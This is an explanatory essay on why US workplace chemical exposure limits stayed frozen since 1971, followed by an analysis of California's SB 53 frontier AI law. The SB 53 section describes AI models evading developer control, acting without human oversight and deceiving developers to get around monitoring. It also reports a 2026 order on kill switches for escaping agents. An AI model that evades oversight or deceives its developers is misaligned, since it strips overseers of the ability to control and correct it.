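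Another comparison is harder to explain this way. For 28 substances, Roach and Rappaport compared the committee's reasons for the 1976 limit with what the original researchers had reported. If the committee had relied on studies that found no harm, the two should have agreed. They clearly agreed for only five substances. For 21, the researchers had reported adverse effects below the limit, and the remaining two, carbon disulfide and fluoride, were uncertain. The committee set a limit of 0.1 ppm for chlorine dioxide to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but a study of a pulp factory had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers at lower concentrations. It set a limit of 100 ppm for one glycol ether to avoid complaints about the smell, but when six volunteers entered a chamber containing 95 ppm, four immediately said the smell was too strong to tolerate and wanted to stop.

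Although these comparisons use the 1976 volume, they are also relevant to the 1971 law. For 26 of the 28 substances, the study that Roach and Rappaport quote had been published by 1968, the year ACGIH issued the list that OSHA copied. Some limits changed between 1968 and 1976, so the results do not apply exactly to the earlier list.

The selection of studies leaves the size of the problem uncertain. The method covers only limits with usable human evidence, which excludes the many limits that rested on animal tests or analogy. Older and more obscure papers were harder to find. For 1986, Roach and Rappaport obtained only papers that seemed from ACGIH's summary to include exposures at or below the limit, which makes the two years less comparable. The percentages also include symptoms that people would have had anyway. In the carbon disulfide study, 39 of 100 workers counted as affected because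 they had at least one neurological sign that differed from the average, but Roach and Rappaport say only that the chemical may have contributed.

The evidence therefore does not justify concluding that one worker in six became ill at the legal limits. It better supports the weaker conclusion that health alone did not determine the limits, because that conclusion does not depend on the exact percentage. Roach and Rappaport call the committee's precise reasons "a matter of conjecture".

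### The committee's defenders and critics

One defense of the committee is that it could not compel companies to disclose anything, and without industrial data it would have had to rely even more on animal tests and guesses from similar chemicals. Evidence from workers is also more direct than evidence from animals, provided that someone has measured both their exposure and their health. In a published discussion from 1956, Stokinger accepted that the available data were always incomplete, but said the committee protected against this by building a safety factor into most of its values and reconsidering them periodically.

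The hygienist Dennis Paustenbach defended the committee's integrity in a 1990 editorial. *ACGIH* (Hamilton 1996), a post to an internet newsgroup, quotes it at length. Paustenbach pointed to more than 50 journal papers that documented the committee's approach, and said that members had encouraged others to criticise their methods. He argued that, by the standards of 1990, people would have considered the members "zealots" for protecting workers. The committee's refusal to drop its lead limits at Kehoe's request fits this description. Even an imperfect limit can reduce exposure in factories that would otherwise have no limit at all.

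Even a committee of sincere volunteers would have set weak limits if companies sent it selected data, or if it judged what was possible by existing workplace conditions. It would also have had little chance of discovering the error, since few people were collecting both health and exposure data on the same workers.

Stokinger went further in his published reply to Castleman and Ziem in 1988, writing that in more than 40 years there had been "no instance of serious health effects" when exposures stayed at or below the TLVs. If true, this would matter more than any irregularity in how the committee worked. But Castleman and Ziem had already described evidence against it. By 1964 it was clear that nearly half of asbestos insulation workers were dying of occupational cancer or asbestosis, and their average exposure was of the same order of magnitude as the TLV. In a group of Dow workers exposed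 to benzene, four had died of myelogenous leukaemia, when 0.9 deaths would have been expected. An OSHA scientist put their average exposure at 5.5 ppm, well below ACGIH's limits of 25 ppm and later 10 ppm. Four deaths is a small number, and an average can hide periods of much higher exposure, but Stokinger needed to explain both cases to defend his claim of "no instance".

Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and former chairman of the committee, also replied in 1988, but he did not help the defence much. According to Roach and Rappaport, he hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants. He had complained more specifically in 1975, in his letter to Stokinger retiring from the committee. He believed an industry representative had recommended 100 ppm for ethylene glycol, although volunteers had found that concentration intolerable within minutes. He added that industry representatives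 often proposed limits much higher than the action levels in their own plants. Elkins wrote the letter after Dow and DuPont had joined the committee's work, so it is better evidence about the 1970s than about the 1968 list.

Consultants with industrial clients had served on the committee much earlier. Arthur Vorwald, who joined in 1951, ran a laboratory that did research for asbestos manufacturers, and while on the committee he evaluated compensation cases for companies. Paul Gross, a member from 1964, also did confidential research for an asbestos company. The asbestos limit came from a 1938 Public Health Service study, so neither man wrote it. In early 1968 the committee considered stating that there was no known safe limit for crocidolite, a type of asbestos, but it dropped the idea before publishing that year's list. Castleman and Ziem do not establish who persuaded the committee to drop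 it.

ACGIH changed its procedures after the 1988 criticism, and a 1993 article on the TLVs credited it with formal safeguards against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem replied in 1994 that ACGIH had done "practically nothing". Under its policy, a member who suspected a conflict was to discuss it with the committee's chairman, who would help resolve it privately. Members did not have to disclose their consulting income, even to ACGIH. ACGIH had also declined to bar them from working on limits for substances made by companies that paid them.

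ACGIH dropped the unpublished company reports from the edition of the *Documentation* that began to appear in 1991 and cited only published literature. But it did not reconsider the limits that had depended on those reports. For 85 percent of the substances whose entries it revised in 1991, the committee had not examined the limit in the previous five years. When one member found data that seemed to call for a review of the ethylene oxide limit, the committee voted against a review. Castleman and Ziem thought ACGIH had concealed the influence of companies instead of eliminating it.

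They also wanted an end to the claim that the limits protect "nearly all workers", which ACGIH still makes. ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) states that the committee aims to develop "health-based" guidelines, but the committee's annual report for 1948, the year it raised the arsenic limit, acknowledged that setting limits involved balancing workers' health against the cost to industry.

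## Why did the legal limits stay almost unchanged?

OSHA's two-year shortcut for adopting existing standards ended in April 1973. Since then, changing a limit has required the full procedure in section 6(b) of the OSH Act, which usually takes years for a single substance. ACGIH, meanwhile, kept revising its list of recommended limits. By 1987 it recommended lower limits than OSHA's for 234 substances and had added 168 substances that OSHA did not regulate (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991, *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard*). OSHA tried to catch up in 1989 with one rule for 428 substances. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1992, and the 1971 limits came back into force.

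### The procedure for changing a limit

For toxic substances, section 6(b) requires OSHA to choose the limit that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health, even after a working lifetime of regular exposure. OSHA must publish its proposal, accept comments for at least 30 days, hold a public hearing if anyone asks for one, and publish its reasons for the final standard.

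GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps that OSHA typically follows:

1. OSHA announces that it is working on a hazard, and meets employers, unions and other interested parties.
2. Its staff estimate the risk to workers. For the most expensive standards, outside scientists must review the analysis.
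3. Staff and contractors visit workplaces to learn which controls would work and what they would cost. They usually need the employer's permission. If OSHA also wants to survey an industry, designing the survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year.
4. If the standard would seriously affect many small businesses, OSHA consults a panel of them, which takes several months.
5. The White House budget office reviews the draft, and OSHA publishes it for comment.
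6. An administrative law judge presides over a hearing, where participants can submit evidence and may be able to cross-examine witnesses.
7. OSHA revises the text in light of the evidence, sends it back to the budget office and publishes the final standard.

Congress and successive presidents added many of these steps in 1980 or later. Once a standard is final, anyone it harms has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The court upholds the standard if "substantial evidence" supports it, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Most federal agencies face an easier test, under which a court overturns a rule only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

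### Benzene and cotton dust

In 1971 OSHA adopted ANSI's average limit of 10 ppm for benzene. Later in the decade OSHA concluded that benzene causes leukaemia and that the evidence did not show any safe level of exposure. It therefore cut the limit to 1 ppm, the lowest level it considered feasible. Oil companies and others sued, an appeals court set the new limit aside in 1978, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1980.

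No opinion had majority support, but since 1981 lower courts have generally followed the leading one. The justices who joined it relied on the Act's definition of a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make employment safe, and reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if workers there face a significant risk of harm. OSHA therefore had to show that benzene posed a significant risk at 10 ppm before it could lower the limit, and it had made no such finding.

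The opinion also criticised OSHA's handling of harms other than cancer. OSHA had evidence of blood disorders at 25 to 40 ppm and of slight blood changes at lower levels. It argued that regulators customarily set limits 10 to 100 times below the lowest harmful level, but it did not estimate how many workers would fall ill at 10 ppm.

The Court gave examples of significant risk rather than a precise definition. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene might well. OSHA has since treated one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career as clearly significant, according to its *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). It estimated that 45 years of exposure to hexavalent chromium at 5 µg/m³ would cause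 more than ten cases of lung cancer per 1,000 workers.

The Court allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable science supported them, and did not demand scientific certainty. But its test favours existing limits. In 1971 OSHA could adopt a limit without any evidence of its own, and almost a quarter of ACGIH's 1968 values rested on analogies with other chemicals. To make one of those limits stricter, OSHA now has to show that workers face a significant risk at the existing level. If nobody has studied the chemical well enough to estimate the risk, the old limit stays, even if the original reasons for it were weak.

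OSHA won the cotton dust case in 1981. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, a lung disease of textile workers, and the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to show that the benefits of its standard justified the costs. Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection was achievable.

OSHA must still show that a standard is achievable. In a case about lead, another appeals court held that a typical firm must be able to meet the limit in most of its operations. The costs must not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, although some marginal firms may fail. OSHA may require an industry to develop better technology, but it must support its prediction that the technology will work. Several courts have required a separate analysis for each industry, which is a lot of work for a solvent used in many industries. One court has since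 accepted an analysis of the same activity across many industries.

OSHA restarted work on benzene in July 1983, published a proposal in December 1985 and issued the final standard in September 1987. The new limit was 1 ppm, the figure the Supreme Court had rejected seven years earlier. In the meantime, employers could legally expose workers to an average of 10 ppm.

### How long a standard takes

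GAO found that the 58 significant standards OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months from first public announcement to final rule. Health standards averaged six years and four months, and safety standards, such as those for scaffolds and machinery, averaged eight and a half years. These figures leave out projects that OSHA had abandoned or not yet finished, so they understate the difficulty of completing a standard.

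OSHA took an average of 70 months to develop the standards it completed in the 1980s, 118 months for those in the 1990s and 91 months for those in the 2000s, although it completed only ten in that last decade. In 2012, a GAO director told a Senate committee that a quarter of OSHA's standards had taken ten years or more and that in some cases GAO could not tell why, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

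The officials and experts whom GAO interviewed blamed the growing number of procedural steps, changes in OSHA's priorities and strict review by the courts. Some also thought OSHA had become nervous about setting standards after losing in court. Nine of the 58 standards had deadlines from Congress or a court, and these took an average of four years and seven months, about half as long as the others. The deadlines may not fully explain the difference, because Congress also exempted at least three of these standards from some of the usual steps.

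The standard for hexavalent chromium took more than twelve years, from July 1993 to February 2006. *Selected science* accuses companies of a campaign to undermine it, and the paper's supporting documents include a 1996 agreement for a consultancy, ChemRisk, to work for an industry group, the Chrome Coalition. The paper is not neutral, because one of its three writers belonged to an organisation that had joined a lawsuit to force OSHA to issue the standard. Even so, the procedure gives companies many chances to contest the evidence, and any delay leaves the old limit in force.

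The fastest of the 58 standards took only 15 months. This was the 1989 rule on air contaminants, which the courts later threw out.

### The 1989 rule

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 health standards for individual substances. It said that at that rate, reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades, and it would never keep up with new ones. Its director, John Pendergrass, had therefore started a project in spring 1987 to update the 1971 limits as a group.

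OSHA again relied on ACGIH. It considered only substances for which ACGIH's 1987–88 list had a stricter limit than OSHA's, or a limit where OSHA had none. For most of them, it checked whether studies had found harm at concentrations the existing rules allowed and used its judgement to choose a lower limit, sometimes with a safety factor, without calculating how many workers would become ill. About 90 percent of the final limits were identical to ACGIH's.

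OSHA published the proposal in June 1988 and the final rule in January 1989. The final rule lowered the limits for 212 substances, set limits for 164 that had none, left 51 unchanged and raised the limit for carbon dioxide. OSHA predicted that the rule would prevent an average of 683 deaths a year. OSHA's standards for individual substances often required employers to monitor the air or offer medical examinations, but this rule did not.

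Congress had created NIOSH partly to recommend standards to OSHA, but OSHA planned the project without it. In November 1987, after OSHA had decided to use ACGIH's list, NIOSH asked to take part. In early 1988, OSHA gave it six weeks to comment on the proposed limits. At the hearings that summer, NIOSH submitted more than 4,000 pages of testimony and documents.

Robinson and colleagues compared NIOSH's evidence and recommendations with OSHA's final rule. NIOSH had presented evidence that OSHA's limits for 98 substances were too weak. It had recommended a specific limit for 50 of these, and OSHA's was higher every time. The median ratio of OSHA's limit to NIOSH's was 2.5, but the mean was 71 because OSHA's limits for a few substances, including some chromium compounds, were 500 or 1,000 times higher. OSHA also left out 42 substances that NIOSH wanted it to regulate, because ACGIH had no TLV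 for them.

These ratios cover only the limits that NIOSH objected to, and the other limits in the rule may have been closer to its advice. NIOSH warned that some of its recommendations were outdated, and it had not assessed whether employers could meet them. Still, OSHA had claimed that ACGIH's list was the only available basis for such a broad rule, and Robinson and colleagues showed that OSHA had an alternative for many substances. NIOSH had proposed numerical limits for about 176 substances, which was too few to replace ACGIH's list but enough to correct parts of it.

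The table gives average limits in ppm for five solvents. The ACGIH, NIOSH and 1989 figures are converted from those in Robinson and colleagues and rounded.

| Solvent | OSHA, 1971 | ACGIH, 1987–88 | NIOSH's advice | OSHA, 1989 | OSHA, from 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Carbon disulfide | 20 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 10 | 5 | 2 (ceiling) | 2 | 10 |
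| Perchloroethylene | 100 | 50 | Minimise exposure | 25 | 100 |
| Trichloroethylene | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

All five of the 1971 limits were still in the 2016 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. OSHA's 1989 limits for acetone and trichloroethylene matched ACGIH's, as OSHA's limits usually did. For the other three substances, OSHA chose a stricter limit than ACGIH had, which it did in ten of the 98 cases on Robinson and colleagues' list.

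Some of the company influence on the TLVs also carried over into the rule. According to Castleman and Ziem's research, DuPont's representatives were largely responsible for the TLV for MOCA, a chemical used in making plastics. OSHA adopted the same limit, which was 73 times the one NIOSH recommended.

### Why the court struck it down

The update had wide support from employers and unions, but some on each side went to court to challenge a total of 23 of the 428 limits.

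A group of industry associations, including those for steelmakers, mining companies and dry cleaners, argued that OSHA had put too many substances into one rule, relied on general findings and allowed too little time for comment. The dry cleaners also disputed OSHA's limit of 25 ppm for perchloroethylene, their main solvent. They said that OSHA had not shown a significant cancer risk and that their businesses could not meet the limit.

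The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, thought OSHA's shortcuts had made the limits systematically too weak. It argued that perchloroethylene still posed a significant cancer risk at 25 ppm and that industry might be able to reach 10 ppm. It objected to using ACGIH's list to choose which substances to cover, and to the lack of monitoring and medical examinations. It also saw no reason to give employers four years to install ventilation and other controls when OSHA had said existing technology was good enough.

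In July 1992, the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that heard the challenges, rejected some of these objections (*American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, on Justia). The court held that OSHA could regulate many substances in one rule and use ACGIH's list to decide which ones to consider, and that the comment period had been long enough. But it also held that each limit needed its own evidence and explanation, and it found that OSHA had not provided them.

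For most substances, OSHA had summarised some studies and stated that the new limit would reduce a significant risk, without estimating the risk or explaining how the studies led to that limit. Its limit for bismuth telluride, a compound used in electronics, seemed to be based on one study that found almost no effects in animals at several times the limit. It had cited no studies for aluminium welding fumes. Where OSHA had applied safety factors, it had not explained how it chose them.

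The court also found limits that were too weak on OSHA's own figures. OSHA estimated that vinyl bromide would still cause 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at the new limit, 40 times the rate it usually used as a guide to significant risk. OSHA said only that it lacked the time and resources to analyse the substance in more detail, and did not claim that a lower limit was infeasible.

OSHA's evidence on cost and technology had a similar weakness. The agency had surveyed 5,700 firms, but it mostly analysed them in broad sectors. Dry cleaners were in the same sector as funeral services, shoe repairers and photography studios. OSHA compared the cost of controlling perchloroethylene, which only the dry cleaners would pay, with the profits of the whole sector, and this made the cost look smaller than it was. Factories that used the same solvent to remove grease from metal were in other sectors,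 and OSHA had not analysed them.

The court struck down all 428 limits, including the 405 that nobody had challenged individually. It accepted that OSHA had meant well and that a broad rule might be the only practical way to update so many limits. But it said that Congress would have to change the Act before OSHA could use that approach.

Peg Seminario, the AFL-CIO's director of occupational safety and health, agreed with much of the court's reasoning but called the outcome "extreme and unfortunate", as Knaus reports in *Toxic Decision*. She thought the unchallenged limits should have stayed in force while OSHA reconsidered the others. That would have avoided the oddest result of the case, which was that the court rejected the 1989 limits because OSHA had not justified each one, and so restored the 1971 limits, which OSHA had never had to justify individually. But the dry cleaners had a reasonable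 complaint, because an agency cannot know whether they can afford a limit if it averages their costs with those of funeral parlours.

### After the ruling

OSHA asked the court to rehear the case, and the court refused. The government decided not to go to the Supreme Court, and on 23 March 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits. In *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice that removed the new limits from the regulations, OSHA admitted that many of the old limits were out of date and did not protect workers well enough. Only the new limit for grain dust survived, because the court let stand a settlement that the AFL-CIO and the grain industry had already reached with OSHA.

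OSHA then tried a smaller project. In 1995 it began working with NIOSH to choose priorities, and they narrowed 60 substances to 20. Almost everyone at a public meeting in 1996 agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan. OSHA picked seven substances for detailed study, including carbon disulfide and manganese. After several years of research it gave up on making a rule. Exposure to some of the substances had fallen considerably, partly because companies had voluntarily introduced controls. For others, OSHA thought the remaining analysis would cost too much.

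By 2014 OSHA had limits for about 470 substances, roughly 30 of them under detailed standards of their own. These included asbestos, benzene, cadmium and lead. The number of chemicals that American companies made or imported in large quantities was more than 7,600. In October of that year OSHA published a request for information, a document that asks for advice and does not itself propose a rule. It wanted ideas for producing the required evidence faster:

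- using evidence about one chemical to set limits for similar ones;
- using computer models to predict exposures in workplaces;
- studying feasibility mainly in the industries with the highest exposures;
- assigning precautions to broad categories of hazard, without a numerical limit for each chemical.

If OSHA set limits by comparing similar chemicals, it would still have to persuade a court that the comparison was good evidence of a significant risk.

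OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2015), a follow-up notice, extended the comment deadline from April to October 2015. That autumn the head of OSHA, David Michaels, called the limits "dangerously out of date". Ninety-five percent of the limits had not changed since 1971, according to *OSHA* (2015), a report of his remarks in the trade magazine ISHN.

### Did industry's influence cause the freeze?

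Companies' influence on ACGIH's list was probably not the main reason for the freeze, because ACGIH's own values changed despite it. Even with employees of Dow and DuPont drafting some of the limits, ACGIH's list became stricter than OSHA's for many substances. Many of the newer values may also have been too weak, but the private committee was still revising its list while the government's copy barely changed.

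The states' responses after the 1992 ruling also suggest that the procedure mattered more than the limits' origin. Twenty-five states and territories, including California, ran their own workplace safety programmes with OSHA's approval. The ruling did not directly affect them, because they had adopted their standards under state law and the OSH Act allowed them to be stricter than OSHA. Some kept enforcing the 1989 limits or an equivalent, while state laws required others to return to the old limits when OSHA did. In both groups, the 1989 limits came mostly from ACGIH, so their origin cannot explain why only some states kept them.

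Rulemaking under section 6(b) was faster at first. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* describes how NIOSH sent OSHA its recommendations on asbestos in February 1972. OSHA issued a final standard in June, less than four months later, and scheduled a further 60 percent cut in the limit for 1976. It also cut the vinyl chloride limit the same year that the cancer deaths among workers became known. The Supreme Court had not yet required OSHA to prove a significant risk, and many of the later procedural steps did not exist.

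The court rulings cannot be the whole explanation, because OSHA changed only a few limits even in the 1970s. Asbestos and vinyl chloride were urgent because they had already killed workers, and OSHA did not give the same attention to hundreds of less notorious chemicals. It had to investigate each substance separately, with limited staff, and the Act did not require it to review the old limits.

Companies helped keep some limits in place, mainly by going to court. They won the benzene case and were among those who challenged the 1989 rule. But the AFL-CIO also challenged that rule, and not all employers opposed change. In 2011 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote to the Labor Department in support of updating the limits.

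The 1989 update was also harder to defend because ACGIH was the source of the numbers, and its recommendations did not include the estimates of risk and feasibility that the courts required. ACGIH explained in the introduction to its 1987 list that it based some values on preventing disease and others on avoiding irritation or nuisance, and the court pointed out that a consultant's advice might not follow the criteria in the Act. OSHA would have had part of the same problem if it had relied on NIOSH, which did not study feasibility either.

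The limits stayed almost unchanged much more because they were hard to revise than because of who wrote them. Industry's influence on the original list still mattered, because a weak limit does more harm when it is hard to replace.

### Would automatic updates have been better?

If the 1971 rule had followed each new edition of ACGIH's list, hundreds of legal limits would have become stricter by 1987 without any decision by OSHA. The limit for acetone, for example, would have fallen from 1,000 ppm to 750 ppm.

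If the law had automatically followed ACGIH's list, it would also have adopted ACGIH's mistakes. NIOSH considered 98 of the limits in the 1989 rule too weak, and 76 of those were identical to the TLV, so following the list would have produced the same 76 limits. ACGIH also sometimes raised its values. Its 1970 increase for tetraethyl lead, for example, would have automatically weakened the legal limit.

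The legal objection to automatically adopting ACGIH's updated limits is that it hands lawmaking to a private body. Employers would face penalties for breaking limits that no public official had approved, and companies and workers would have no right to a hearing before a limit changed. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, the court said OSHA could rely on ACGIH's recommendations as it would on any other expert consultant's, but had to decide for itself whether each limit met the requirements of the Act, and explain why.

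In the benzene opinion, the justices warned that if the Act let OSHA regulate without first showing a significant risk, Congress might have given the agency so much lawmaking power that the Act was unconstitutional. That concern seems stronger for a private association like ACGIH, which can revise its list whenever it likes, than for OSHA, whose decisions the courts can review and whose powers Congress can change. ACGIH also does not consider whether employers can meet its values, so a new edition could make a limit binding on an industry that had no way to comply.

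Congress could avoid this objection by requiring a public agency to review the limits regularly. The Clean Air Act does this for certain outdoor air pollutants, and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that the requirement had helped them set standards. When the court struck down the 1989 rule, the Senate was considering a bill from Edward Kennedy and Howard Metzenbaum that would have made OSHA update its exposure limits every three years, based on NIOSH's recommendations. The AFL-CIO supported it. Twenty years later, GAO found that the OSH Act still did not require periodic reviews.

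A deadline alone would not have been enough. As Knaus noted at the time, the bill did not directly address the problems the court had raised, so OSHA would still have had to prove risk and feasibility for every substance, only faster. Some experts GAO interviewed therefore wanted Congress to lower the burden of proof. They suggested letting OSHA revise a group of outdated health standards together and use industry consensus standards as support, without analysing each hazard separately. OSHA would again depend on private organisations for the numbers, but it would decide each time whether to adopt them.

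## What does California's SB 53 make binding on AI developers?

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework. But the developer decides most of what the framework promises, so two companies with equally dangerous models can have very different legal duties. The bill became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI laws.

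### Which companies does it cover?

The law sorts developers into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to the model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

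Only large frontier developers have to write a framework. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the Act's fines apply only to large developers.

It is hard to tell from public information exactly which companies are in the upper tier. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models above the computing threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). CSIS therefore concluded that the law would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because Anthropic told legislators that the bill would govern its systems, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, names both Google and Anthropic among the developers under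 the law, which it says took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What must a large developer do?

The framework deals only with catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
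- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time with bad medical advice would be outside this definition.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
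2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether models have reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
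9. making sure that the company carries out these processes;
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

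The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report summarises the risk assessments that the framework called for, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps the developer took to follow the framework. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses only internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It does not have to make those risks public.

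Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
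- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

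The Act also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fines, which depend on the severity of the violation.

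### A strict framework and a lax one

SB 53 sets no capability threshold, requires no particular safeguard and does not make developers get approval before releasing a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, calls this "a very light-touch approach".

Suppose two large frontier developers, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model that can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. Alder states in its framework that it will not release such a model until outside testers have found that its filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests. Birch states in its framework that its managers will review the test results and apply the safeguards they consider appropriate. Both companies then release their models with filters that block 90 percent.

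The two models are equally dangerous, but Alder has broken its framework and Birch has complied with its own, provided that Birch's managers did review the results. The Attorney General can sue Alder even if its model has harmed nobody.

Birch could still break the law by releasing the model without summarising its risk assessments, or by claiming that the filters had passed a test they had failed. It would also break the law if its managers never looked at the results, because its framework promised a review. These duties require Birch to disclose and follow its own process, but not to improve its filters.

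Alder's lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend vaguer promises, but the size of the fine weakens it. The framework duty begins just above $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that. A fine that small gives a company little reason to avoid strict promises or to keep them. A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise might do more damage to a company, through its reputation, than the fine would.

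It is unclear how vague a framework can be. The Act penalises a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so leaving out one of the ten topics would be a violation. But a few general sentences on each topic might be enough, because the law requires the developer to describe only how it "approaches" each one.

A developer can also keep its legal framework separate from any voluntary safety policy. The Act's penalty for broken promises applies to those in the frontier AI framework. If Alder moved its 99 percent commitment into a separate voluntary document, the Attorney General would probably have to show that it was also part of the framework, or that Alder had misled the public about how it manages risk.

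### The veto of SB 1047 and the expert report

California's legislature first tried a stricter approach with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that used 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and created a state board to oversee the rules. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the fine for a first offence could have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it.

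Under SB 1047, Alder and Birch might both have been in violation, because the state could have argued that releasing the model with weak filters posed an unreasonable risk. The companies' own promises would not have settled whether they had complied.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it exempts companies below the revenue threshold from most of its duties.

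After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It compared AI companies' knowledge of their own models with the tobacco industry's concealed knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It said transparency was insufficient without outside assessment, because developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their technology.

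### What changed during 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was supposed to carry out the report's recommendations. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the bill lacked independent audits, and compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to add audits. From 2030, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether a developer had followed its framework. The committee chose the late start to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

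By September, the bill no longer required audits. The committee's later analysis lists the removal of this requirement among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the July draft, including the committee's amendments, with the law.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Description of safety practices | "In specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
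| Duty to follow the framework | "Implement" it | "Implement" and "comply with" it |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| A model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Developer reports it to the state | No report |
| Loss of control that damages only property | Developer reports it to the state | No report, unless the damage is catastrophic |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
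| Ability to shut down a model | Developer says whether it has it | No such disclosure |
| Maximum fine | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million for any violation |

Most of these changes weakened the law, but the explicit duty to comply made it clearer that a broken promise is a violation. The highest possible fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the possible fine for a harmless mistake rose. The July draft reserved the $10 million maximum for developers that had knowingly and repeatedly created a serious danger. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, the maximum was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix the problem. The final law has a single maximum of $1 million for all violations and no grace period.

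California has since revisited the ability to shut down models. In 2026, after several incidents involving OpenAI's models, Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape human control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### How much of the law did industry write?

Companies influenced SB 53, but they did not draft it the way employees of Dow and DuPont drafted some of ACGIH's limits in the 1970s. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The committee's July analysis links only one specific provision, the $100 million revenue threshold, to a company. The threshold matched a figure in a transparency framework that Anthropic had published that month as a model for legislators. The final law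 raised the threshold to $500 million and required developers to describe how they protect model weights, a requirement that CSIS found missing from Anthropic's proposal.

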